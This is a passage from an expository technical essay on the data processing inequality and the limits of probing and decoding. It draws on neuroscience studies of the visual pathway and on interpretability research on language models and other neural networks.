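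DiCarlo and Cox describe a similar proposal for the real visual system, in which some V1 cells pool the signals of others and so respond to the same shape over a range of positions. They argue that the brain can recognize objects without discarding their position. IT neurons tolerate only limited changes in position and size, and a population of such neurons can keep the manifolds apart while preserving information about where an object is and which way it faces.

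Neuroscientists care about flat planes because a single neuron works roughly like a linear classifier. It adds up its inputs with different weights and fires if the total is high enough. Linearly readable information is called explicit because, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain, one downstream neuron could use it in a single step if it received input from enough of the population.

### The same decoder in different areas

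This account predicts that the same linear decoder will read object identity better from later areas. DiCarlo and Cox report a test that Hung, Kreiman, Poggio and DiCarlo published in 2005. Linear classifiers accurately identified an object's category within 300 milliseconds from the firing rates of about 200 IT neurons in macaques, even though the object's position and size varied. The same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of the same size. Nonlinear classifiers did not do much better on IT, so a moderately stronger decoder could apparently extract little more category information there.

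The comparison isn't entirely even. The V1 neurons were simulated. Also, each real V1 neuron responds to only a small patch of the visual field, so 200 of them cover much less of an object than 200 IT neurons do. A fairer test might need many more V1 neurons. Adding them wouldn't improve decoding if the manifolds are as tangled as DiCarlo and Cox believe, but the experiment alone can't rule out that it would.

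Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance (‘Invariance’) Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared IT with V4, the area before it. They found that IT was more selective for combinations of features and more tolerant of changes that leave an object's identity the same. Both must increase for recognition to improve, because a neuron that responds the same way to everything is perfectly tolerant but can't help tell objects apart.

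Rats show a similar progression through four visual areas, V1, LM, LI and LL. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, a decoder learned to distinguish objects in some views and then had to classify them in others. It did best with neurons from LL when the views differed in position, size, rotation or brightness, and the advantage over V1 and LM was statistically significant for all but brightness. In another test, the decoder learned to distinguish two objects at a single position and then had to classify them at positions farther and farther away. With neurons from LL, its performance hardly changed with distance and was higher than with neurons from the other areas.

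Some features barely show up in the responses of an early area. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* (2025) compared responses to textures with natural structure and noise textures without it, using d′, the difference between the average responses to the two kinds relative to their spread. Positive values mean a preference for natural structure. At full contrast, d′ averaged −0.07 across recording sites in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. These values describe individual sites, so a decoder that combined many V1 sites might still tell the textures apart.

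How can an area get better at something without gaining information about it? Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, separate two quantities. With T for the feature and R for the activity, as before:

sensitivity = I(T;R) / H(T)

specificity = I(T;R) / H(R)

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the activity removes. By the data processing inequality, it can only stay the same or fall from one stage to the next. Specificity is the share of the activity's variation that carries information about the feature. It can rise, because a stage may discard variation unrelated to the feature. In the XOR network of the previous section, the sensitivity to the label is 1 at layers 0, 1 and 2. The activity at those layers has an entropy of 2, 1.5 and 1 bits, so the specificity rises from 0.5 to 0.67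 to 1. At layer 3, where random flips damage the label, both drop to 0.53.

Pohl and colleagues say that specificity to complex features such as object category tends to increase along the visual pathway, as does invariance to simpler ones such as orientation. They add that sophisticated models can already decode category from early visual areas, as we would expect from the retina argument.

### A retinal baseline for brain recordings

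Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It tracks this activity almost millisecond by millisecond but locates it only roughly, so a decoder applied to MEG signals may be detecting little more than where light fell on the retina. *Perceptual similarity of visual patterns predicts dynamic neural activation patterns* (Wardle, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2016) uses this possibility as a baseline.

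They showed 20 volunteers 26 patterns made of small striped patches. Each pattern filled all 48 places on a grid of rings and spokes, or 24 of them. For every pair of patterns, they trained a linear decoder at each moment after the patterns appeared, and took easy decoding as a sign that the brain was responding differently to the two patterns.

The retinal model reduces a pattern to a list of 48 ones and zeros marking where the patches are. The more entries differ between two lists, the easier the patterns should be to tell apart. Two full patterns have identical lists, whichever way their stripes run. The lists differ in 24 entries for a full and a half-filled pattern, and in all 48 for two half-filled patterns with no patch locations in common.

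From about 50 milliseconds after a pattern appeared, the model predicted which pairs were easy to decode, and it did so best at 80 milliseconds. After that, position on the retina no longer adequately explained the results. The best predictor overall was how similar the patterns looked to 50 other people, who had rated all 325 pairs online. Its correlation with the MEG data was as high as the noise in the data allowed for any model.

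So decoding these patterns at 80 milliseconds is little evidence that the brain does anything beyond passing on where the patches were. Later decoding needs another explanation. But the baseline is crude. It leaves out the orientation of the stripes, which the retina also transmits, so outperforming it doesn't show that a model captures more than a decoder could get from the retina. For this reason, Wardle and colleagues also tested models based on local orientation and on V1-like filters.

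### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of baseline. They argue against a common assumption, the "decoder's dictum", that successful decoding is strong evidence about what a pattern of brain activity represents. In their sense, the activity represents something only if it carries information about it and plays a role in the system because of that information. They argue that the dictum is false even for linear decoders.

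The case for the dictum is that a linear decoder resembles a neuron, so the brain can read whatever the decoder can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear decoders are "informationally greedy", because training finds any weights that separate the conditions, whether or not anything in the brain combines the signals that way. One of their examples is orientation decoding in V1. The columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation are too fine for fMRI to resolve directly, and researchers still disagree about what the decoder picks up. It might be uneven sampling of the columns, a large-scale bias toward lines that point outward from the center of gaze, or activity at the edges of the stimulus.

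Greedy decoding can also rank brain areas in the wrong order. Most neurons in MT+ signal the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues, whom Ritchie and colleagues cite, decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in MT+. Negative results can mislead too. Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode the identity of faces from fMRI in the front part of the macaque's face-processing system, even though recordings from single neurons show that identity is strongly present there.

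These examples weaken comparisons between brain areas, mostly those made with fMRI. A 3-millimeter voxel in V1 contains roughly 40,000 neurons, and a decoder's accuracy depends on how their preferences happen to average out. The comparisons of IT with V1 and V4 used recorded or simulated neuronal firing, so they don't have this problem. They do share the other problem, because the weights a decoder learns for 200 neurons needn't match the connections of any real cell.

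de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the trouble to a missing part of Shannon's theory. Shannon described a transmitter, a channel and a receiver. In most brain imaging, they say, the experimenter is the receiver, although the question is what the rest of the cortex can receive.

De-Wit and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that sends current along a wire to a heater. In one design, the heater runs for as long as current flows. In another, each pulse of current toggles the heater on or off. Someone who measures only the wire can't tell what the current does, because that depends on the heater. Similarly, a V1 neuron might fire reliably when an edge appears, while later areas respond only to the timing of its spikes or to a pattern across many cells. De-Wit and colleagues would therefore look for the effects of V1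 activity on areas that get direct input from it, such as V2 and MT.

They also say that no information is objective, because it always depends on a receiver. That is too strong for mutual information, which depends only on how often each stimulus and each pattern of activity occur together. Their criticism does apply to inferring that the brain uses information because it is present. Decoding objects from the retina is an extreme case of the experimenter acting as the receiver, because no neuron receives the spikes of the whole retina and picks out cups in one step.

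### Downstream neurons and behavior

Defenders of linear decoding can accept much of this and still say that a linear decoder shows what a later neuron could use, without claiming that any neuron does use it. That is enough to rule out the retina as the place where object category becomes explicit. But a linear decoder only approximates what a neuron could use. Ivanova and colleagues note that many computations in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, are nonlinear, so a real neuron may extract more than a linear decoder can. It may also extract less, if it isn't connected to all the cells the decoder has access to.

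Relating decoding to behavior can give better evidence that the brain uses the decoded information. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people had to tell shapes apart during fMRI. Decoders could read the shape's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a higher area involved in object recognition. Decoding from the higher area worked when people answered correctly and failed when they made mistakes, while decoding from early visual cortex didn't differ between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the higher area.

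Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, asked whether a single rule could account for behavior across many tasks. They measured human performance on 64 object recognition tests with thousands of images, and found that learned weighted sums of inferior temporal (IT) firing rates predicted it accurately. A match with human performance across tests is harder to get by accident than a high score, because the decoder has to do worse on the tests that people find harder.

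Ritchie and colleagues still don't think predicting behavior is enough. Activity in V1 predicts whether a person will see certain visual illusions, but V1 may simply affect later areas that determine what the person reports. They prefer studies in which the arrangement of the activity predicts behavior through a psychological model. In two such studies, Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues measured how far the activity for each object lay from a linear decoder's boundary between categories. People categorized objects faster when the activity lay farther from the boundary, as expected if distance reflects how clear the evidence is.

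All of these links to behavior depend on limiting the decoder. Without a limit, a decoder could take the output of the retina, apply the same processing as the visual system up to IT, and then apply Majaj's weighted sums. By the construction in the previous section, this decoder would predict human performance just as well as the one on IT.

Interventions provide the most direct evidence that the brain uses decodable information. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated MT neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion, and monkeys became more likely to report that direction.

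### What the retina does compute

The retina reorganizes and compresses the visual signal before it leaves the eye. It has about 100 million photoreceptors but only about a million ganglion cells. Brackbill and colleagues describe the roughly 20 types of ganglion cell in primates as encoding different features, including bright spots of certain sizes, texture and movement.

Direction of motion is the clearest case. In rabbits, for example, some ganglion cells fire strongly when something moves one way across their part of the visual field and hardly at all when it moves the opposite way. A single photoreceptor can't distinguish the two directions, because it responds to the light at one point and the same amount of light passes over it either way. Inhibition from neighboring cells in the retina cancels the ganglion cell's response to movement in one direction.

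A decoder that reads direction from these ganglion cells is therefore reading something the retina computed. The decoder's score alone couldn't show this, because it would be just as high if the photoreceptors already signaled direction and the ganglion cells only relayed it. The evidence comes from comparing the ganglion cells with the photoreceptors that supply them, and from tracing the inhibition that makes the ganglion cells selective for direction.

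## Checking that the stages form a chain

The data processing inequality applies to two stages only if everything that reaches the later one passes through the earlier one. Before comparing stages, a researcher has to check whether the recorded activity covers every route by which earlier signals reach the later stage. For an artificial network, the researcher can usually check this from the wiring diagram.

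Let R₁ and R₂ be the recorded activity at two stages. They form a chain with the label if I(T;R₂|R₁) = 0, the condition that the proof relied on. If information can get around the recording, this term may be positive, and the chain rule gives

I(T;R₂) = I(T;R₁) − I(T;R₁|R₂) + I(T;R₂|R₁)

The last term is the information that reaches stage 2 by another route. Stage 2 has more information than stage 1 if it gains more by that route than it loses from stage 1.

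In the XOR network from earlier, layer 2 keeps only a XOR b and has no information about a. Suppose we add a wire that carries a from the input straight to layer 3, and layer 3 outputs a alongside its noisy copy of layer 2. The information about a is then 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 bits at layers 0 to 3. The rise at layer 3 doesn't contradict the theorem, because we didn't record the wire. If we record the wire's value together with layers 1 and 2, the information about a is 1 bit at every layer.

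A bypass like this never affects comparisons with the complete input. Everything in the network comes from the input, apart from noise unrelated to the label, so no layer can hold more information about the label than the complete input does.

### One token or the whole sequence

In a transformer, the residual stream forms a chain if the recording covers all token positions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the vectors at all positions after any layer determine the next-token probabilities. The proof shows that every later step up to the output, in both attention and the MLPs, uses only the current vectors and fixed weights. Attention multiplies each vector by fixed weights to get a query, a key and a value, then uses the queries and keys to determine how much of each value each position receives.

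They also tested this on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with the prompts "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?". At one layer, they replaced the residual stream of the France prompt with that of the Australia prompt. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australia prompt. This follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence about what the model has learned, but it is an easy way to check that recording software hasn't missed a route that information takes through the model.

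The chain can still break in practice if the saved data leave out token positions or the vectors of earlier tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, and Qasim and colleagues couldn't rebuild those layers' keys from the vectors without each token's place in the window. Text-generation software usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes new vectors only for the latest one, so someone who saves only those new vectors has recorded a single position.

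The vectors at a single token position don't form a chain across layers, because attention brings in information from other tokens. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, gave the Pythia language models sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". At layer 0, the vector for "lamb" is the same in both. If the sentences are equally common, whether the lamb is food or an animal is one bit of information, and that vector contains none of it. Later layers can bring in information from the adjective, and the vector for "lamb" can then hold the full bit. The information at that position really does increase, but the sequence as a whole held the bit from the start, in the vector for "marinated" or "friendly".

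The rise in probe accuracy may come from copying rather than computation. An attention head could copy the adjective's vector to the position of "lamb", where a probe would read information that was already available one word earlier. If a probe on the adjective's own layer 0 vector does just as well, copying is enough to explain the rise.

Rivière and Trott found attention heads that could do this copying. In the smallest Pythia model, one head in layer 3 gave on average 76% of its attention to the adjective when processing the ambiguous noun. When they inserted a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mostly to "of", so it largely attends to the previous token. Another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective. The researchers then zeroed the weights that determine where these two heads attend. This made the model's vectors for ambiguous nouns worse at predicting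 people's ratings of how related two uses of a word are, and the drop was larger than for other heads in that layer. In a model about 30 times as large, the effect was tiny, perhaps because other heads do the same thing. These results show that the heads help separate the meanings, but not whether they copy the adjective itself or something the model has already computed from it.

In most current language models, a token's vector can reflect only the tokens before it. Rivière and Trott therefore left out ambiguous verbs, such as "broke" in "broke the promise", because the words that settle their meaning come afterwards. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) didn't always exclude such cases in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They found that a word's vectors in two contexts differ most in the middle layers of three models. But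 one of their pairs contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". The vectors for "bank" differ only because of the words before it, and neither can reflect the river or the deposit. In another experiment, they swapped vectors between sentences such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The same words come before "bank" in both sentences, so its vector is identical at every layer and swapping it can't change anything. A probe for the meaning would have to read a later position.

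The last position is a special case because, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, its vector almost certainly identifies the whole prompt. One layer is enough for this in principle, so the information at the last position may already reach its maximum at layer 1.

At other positions, a token's vector can gain information from the context while losing some of the information available from the word alone. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) isolate the gain by giving the probe both the token's layer 0 vector and its later one.

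Averaging over positions, as Leung did with Gemma, breaks the chain too. "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" contain the same tokens, so their average vectors at layer 0 are identical and hold no information about which animal chased the other. Once attention has combined each word with the ones before it, the averages can differ.

The positions a probe reads can greatly affect its accuracy. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing, would choose on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while a probe that could attend to the whole sequence was right 88%. The second probe is also more powerful, so the extra positions may not account for the entire gap.

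### Connections that skip stages

In a U-Net, a type of network that outlines objects in medical images, long connections carry the output of early layers directly to late ones. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, trained a 23-layer U-Net to outline cell nuclei. Its long connections ran from layer 1 to 20, 3 to 17, 5 to 14 and 7 to 11. Early in training, the estimated information about the image rose at the four receiving layers. Such estimates can be unreliable, as the VGG16 example showed, but here the long connections make a real rise possible. To restore the chain at layer 12, a researcher would have to record that layer together with the outputs of layers 1, 3 and 5, which feed into later layers.

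A bypass matters only if it carries information that the recorded layer lacks. After about 1,000 rounds of training, layer 17 had as much information about the network's output as any other layer. Lee and Bajić predicted from this that the connection from layer 1 to layer 20 was no longer necessary, and a network they trained without it eventually performed as well as the one with it.

Alain and Bengio built a more extreme example, a 128-layer network with a connection that skipped the first half. After training, their probes found no useful signal in the skipped half, although the network had learned. Someone who didn't know about the connection might think the layer where it rejoins had computed the signal found there, when the connection had only carried the input to that layer.

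In a transformer, a layer's input x skips around the layer's computation f and is added to its output, and the next layer receives only the sum, x + f(x). The full residual stream therefore forms a chain. The separate outputs of the attention or MLP parts don't, because f(x) leaves out x, which the next layer also receives. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) concludes that adding a residual connection "breaks the Markov chain", but this is true only if the researcher records f(x) without x.

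Alain and Bengio placed their ResNet-50 probes after the residual additions, but they averaged each channel over the image before training the probes. For Inception v3, another image network, they kept 1,000 random features per layer, out of as many as 426,320. These reduced recordings don't form a chain, even though the complete layers may, so their information about the label could rise with depth.

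In some recent language models, information also reaches later layers by routes outside the residual stream. Raschka's guide to model architectures describes two in Gemma 4 E2B. Only the first 15 of its 35 layers compute their own keys and values. Each of the other 20 reuses those of the most recent earlier layer that computes its own and uses the same type of attention, either windowed or full. The residual stream after layer 20 therefore doesn't determine the output of layer 21 by itself, and the recording must include the reused keys and values. Every layer also adds a vector that depends on the token's identity, through what Raschka calls the per-layer embedding path. The residual stream could lose information about the token's identity and regain it one layer later. A recording that includes the tokens as well as the stream accounts for this.

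Another design, Attention Residuals, replaces the running sum altogether. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers:

input to layer l = α₀·(embedding) + α₁·(output of layer 1) + … + αₗ₋₁·(output of layer l−1)

The weights α differ from layer to layer, so an early output can get almost no weight in one layer and a lot in the next. Information can therefore drop out of the layer inputs and return later. To restore the chain, a researcher has to keep the embedding and every earlier output. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of this method that takes fewer resources and adds up the outputs in blocks of eight layers. For that model, the researcher has to keep the embedding, the sum for each finished block and the partial sum for the current one.

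### Sampled tokens

A language model usually writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one at random using those probabilities, and adding it to the input before repeating the process. If the label is a fact about the prompt, such as whether a review is positive, the random draws depend on that fact only through the prompt. The longer text and its vectors therefore never hold more information about the label than the prompt did.

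The recording must still include the sampled tokens, because the same prompt can lead to different texts. Together, the prompt and the sampled tokens determine every vector in the network, which is enough to restore the chain.

This also affects how to read a depth profile, the curve of probe performance against layer. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compares a transformer that answers directly with one that first writes out its reasoning. In the direct model, a linear probe can't read the final answer from early layers but improves with depth. In the model that reasons first, the probe does well at every depth. By the time it answers, this model has already run once for each token of the reasoning, and the written text feeds the results back in as input, so the probe's success in early layers doesn't show that those layers work out the answer.

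### When the label is the model's own answer

So far the label has been a fact about the input, at the start of the chain. Researchers also use probes to predict what a model will do, and then the label comes at the end:

X → R₁ → R₂ → … → A

R₁ can affect the model's answer A only through R₂, so the proof of the theorem also works in reverse and gives I(A;R₂) ≥ I(A;R₁). Information about the answer therefore can't fall with depth, which Lee and Bajić state alongside the usual inequality.

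The original XOR network, without the extra wire, shows both directions if we treat its noisy layer 3 as its answer:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits about a XOR b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Bits about the network's own answer | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |

Information about the answer rises only where the random flips happen. Without noise, it can't rise either, so it stays exactly level.

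In a language model, the randomness comes from sampling tokens. Suppose a model reasons in writing about a question and reaches answer A in 70% of runs and B in the rest. Before it starts to write, its activity is the same in every run. A probe on that activity must give the same prediction every time, so it can't be right more than 70% of the time, however powerful it is. Given that activity, the remaining uncertainty about the answer is 0.881 bits.

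The limit can rise as the model writes. Suppose that after one sentence, three quarters of the runs are at a point where the model has a 90% chance of answering A, and the rest are at a point where it has a 10% chance. The overall share of A is still 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, but a probe can now be right 90% of the time, and the uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits. Once the model has written its answer, the limit is 100%.

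For a whole test set, the limit on a probe's accuracy is the share of runs that end in a question's most common answer, averaged over all the questions. Researchers can estimate it by running each question many times. If a probe's accuracy is above the limit, they may have recorded the activity too late, or the test set may be so small that the probe exceeded the limit by chance.

A probe can reach the limit even if the model hasn't yet computed its answer. An unlimited probe could run the rest of the model many times from the recorded activity and predict the most common answer. If the model always picks the most probable token rather than sampling, the limit is 100% for every question, even one that takes thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve. The written reasoning plays the same role here as the visual cortex does in the retina problem.

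Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a linear probe, which can't do this. They gave five models from the Gemma and Qwen families questions with two possible answers, and predicted the final answer from the residual stream at the last token before the reasoning. They scored the probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. For spotting anachronisms and judging social behavior, the AUC was at least 0.988 in every model. The models sampled their tokens at random, so the AUC could be this high only if the sampling rarely changed the answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC for anachronisms was 1.000 although the model got 13% of those questions wrong. The probe was therefore predicting the model's answers, including its mistakes.

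For logical deduction, the AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88. Cox and colleagues think the models work out these answers while they write. In support of this, Gemma 2 9B got 90% of these questions right with written reasoning and 65% without. But the AUC may be lower either because the random draws affected the answer or because the prompt settled it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Running each question repeatedly would help distinguish these explanations.

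A model may also need its reasoning to reach an answer that a probe can predict in advance. On sports questions, a probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers with an AUC of 0.956. But when Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on 50 questions the model had answered correctly, the model changed its answer on 52% of them.

### Feedback and partial recordings in brains

Ivanova and colleagues say only that the Markov condition is "potentially true" for perceptual brain regions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that brain areas don't generally form chains. In the primate visual system, about a third of the possible connections between pairs of areas exist. Some skip areas, and signals also travel backward.

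An area that gets signals from V2 directly as well as through V4 may have information that V4 lacks. Feedback makes even the order of the areas unclear, because V1's activity late in a response may depend on what inferior temporal cortex did earlier. The states of the whole brain over time still form a chain, because its state at one moment, together with the signals arriving from the senses, determines its state at the next, apart from noise. Using this chain would require recording every area at every moment, which nobody can do. Researchers can reduce the effect of feedback by using only the earliest part of each response, but this doesn't remove the connections that skip areas.

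The retina argument still holds, because visual information about a new picture has to arrive through the optic nerve however the cortex is wired. A complete record of the retina's output up to a given moment therefore holds at least as much information about the picture as any visual area does, unless the brain could have guessed the picture from earlier ones or from another sense.

Real recordings are also noisy and partial, which would be a problem even if the areas formed a perfect chain. Suppose two successive areas both signal without error whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the two animals are equally common. If the equipment misreads the earlier area 30% of the time and the later one 10% of the time, a decoder is right 70% of the time on the earlier area and 90% on the later one, and the recordings hold 0.119 and 0.531 bits of information about the animal. This doesn't contradict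 the theorem, because the later area receives its signals from the earlier area, not from the recording of it. The theorem only guarantees that the later recording holds no more information than the earlier area itself.

Missing neurons have the same effect as misreadings. If the electrodes sample the later area better than the earlier one, the later area will look more informative. Recording more cells, or showing each picture many times and averaging the responses, can change which area appears to hold more information.

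## Choosing how powerful the probe may be

Probe accuracy often rises with depth even though the amount of information can't increase. When Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on ResNet-50, the error fell from 99% to 31%, and the decrease was spread over almost all of the 16 blocks. The error was 76% after the seventh block and 51% after the thirteenth. It rose only once, by one percentage point, at the eighth block, where the network switches to a coarser grid. The training objective only requires the categories to be linearly readable at the end, so the improvement didn't have to be this steady. Alain and Bengio call any earlier linear readability a by-product.

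In language models, the middle layers often do best. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared the layers of three models on text tasks such as classification. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often about halfway up. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer was on average 60% of the way up in Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on the last token's vector in seven sizes of Qwen2.5, with 100,000 labels. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way up, and the error rose in later layers. At the first layer, the error was between 0.40 and 0.48, which is close to guessing.

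Scores can change with depth in other ways. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that scores on several kinds of task rose, dipped and then recovered near the last layer. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied models that generate text by diffusion rather than word by word, and found that probes for sentiment mostly improved with depth and then leveled off. In the two larger models, the probes scored 86% and 89% at layer 0 and ended above 97%.

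Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain the hump as a gap between estimated and true information. The estimate from a probe's cross-entropy is

estimated information = I(T;R) − average KL(p‖q)

The first term is the true information, which can't rise along a chain. The second is the probe's shortfall, which shrinks as the network makes the feature easier for that probe to read. If the shortfall shrinks quickly at first and the true information falls later, the estimate peaks in the middle.

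They tested this on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, by predicting which of 76 words a clip contained. A linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers. They then built a much stronger probe from all the layers after the probed one plus a linear readout, and trained all of it on the task. Its estimate was always higher than the linear probe's. It fell steeply near the top, but the probe had few layers left to use there, so the fall doesn't show that XLS-R had lost information about the words. The comparison is imperfect because they averaged the activations over time, and the inequality doesn't cover averages.

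In many language models, the last token's vector almost certainly identifies the whole prompt at every layer, so for probes on that token, even the fall after the peak must come from the shortfall.

### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, include the probe's limits in the definition of information. They start with a class V of permitted probes, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(T|R) is the lowest average of −log₂ q(t|r) that any probe q in V can achieve, and H_V(T) is the same quantity for probes that don't see the activity. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

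I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible probe, usable information equals mutual information. V must let a probe ignore the activity, so usable information is never negative. Xu and colleagues also show that for linear regression it equals the share of variance explained, up to a scale factor, so many ordinary probe scores measure usable information. Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, because for a simple enough class the error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

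The XOR network from earlier shows how processing can increase usable information. At layer 0, as with the two units in the negation example, the two inputs with label 1 get the same total score as the two with label 0, whatever the weights. A wrong score raises a logistic probe's loss more than an equally strong right one lowers it, so the probe can't do better than predicting 50% for every input. Its loss is then 1 bit, the same as the entropy of the label, so the usable information is zero.

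At layer 1, the first unit minus twice the second equals the label. A logistic probe can subtract 0.5 from that value and multiply by 10, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.993 and a log loss of 0.01 bits. Larger multipliers bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

| Layer | Mutual information | Usable by a logistic probe | Usable by a threshold probe | Best accuracy of a linear threshold |
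|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 90% |

The logistic column has the hump that Choi and colleagues describe. The 75% at layer 0 comes from the rule "predict 1 unless both bits are 0", which is wrong only for (1, 1). A probe that applies this rule and then reports the right probability on each side of the threshold gains 0.31 bits. Both probes are "linear" in ordinary usage, but their results differ at layer 0. So a linear threshold may beat chance even when a logistic probe does not.

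The proof of the data processing inequality attaches the intermediate layers to a late probe. It still works for usable information if the combined probe belongs to V. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a layer that only adds and scales its inputs can't increase the information usable by linear probes, as long as the probes read all of the layer's inputs and outputs. The increase in the toy network therefore comes from the ReLU.

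Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA, whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computing power, an eavesdropper could encrypt every possible text with that key until one result matched the encrypted text. The encrypted text therefore has the same mutual information with the topic as the original. But if V contains only ordinary language-processing programs, decryption raises the usable information from close to zero to a much higher level.

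Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network may encode a feature so nonlinearly that mutual information is high but usable information is low.

### Should the probe be as strong as possible?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always choose the probe that performs best, however complex, because every probe underestimates the mutual information and a better probe underestimates it by less. Others worry that a strong probe may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues reply that in information theory there is "no difference" between the two, since a probe can learn the task from the activations only if they carry the information.

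This is correct for the claim that a feature is present. It doesn't help determine which layer computed the feature, because an ideal probe would score the same at every layer of a one-to-one model.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted probe scores to depend more on the activations and less on what the probe can learn for itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps in every sentence. "Cat" might always be labeled a verb and "ran" a pronoun. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

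They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model that gives each word a fixed vector, then applies two layers that use context. There were 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

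The larger probe gains a tenth of a percentage point on the real tags but is much better at memorizing random labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units makes it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't reliably help. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, so linear probes are more powerful than people sometimes assume.

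Selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. Between ELMo's first and second layers, the linear probe's accuracy on real tags fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. The rise came entirely from worse performance on the random tags, apparently because individual words are harder to recognize at the second layer. So selectivity can increase with depth even if parts of speech become no easier to decode.

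Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. The best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which doesn't resemble the real task of deciding whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that is itself a language model scored 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

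Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the feature. That is reasonable if it means the probe didn't just memorize its labels. But the information could still have come from an earlier layer.

A control works best when it tests for a specific shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.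 The real probes did better in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they weren't relying on position alone.

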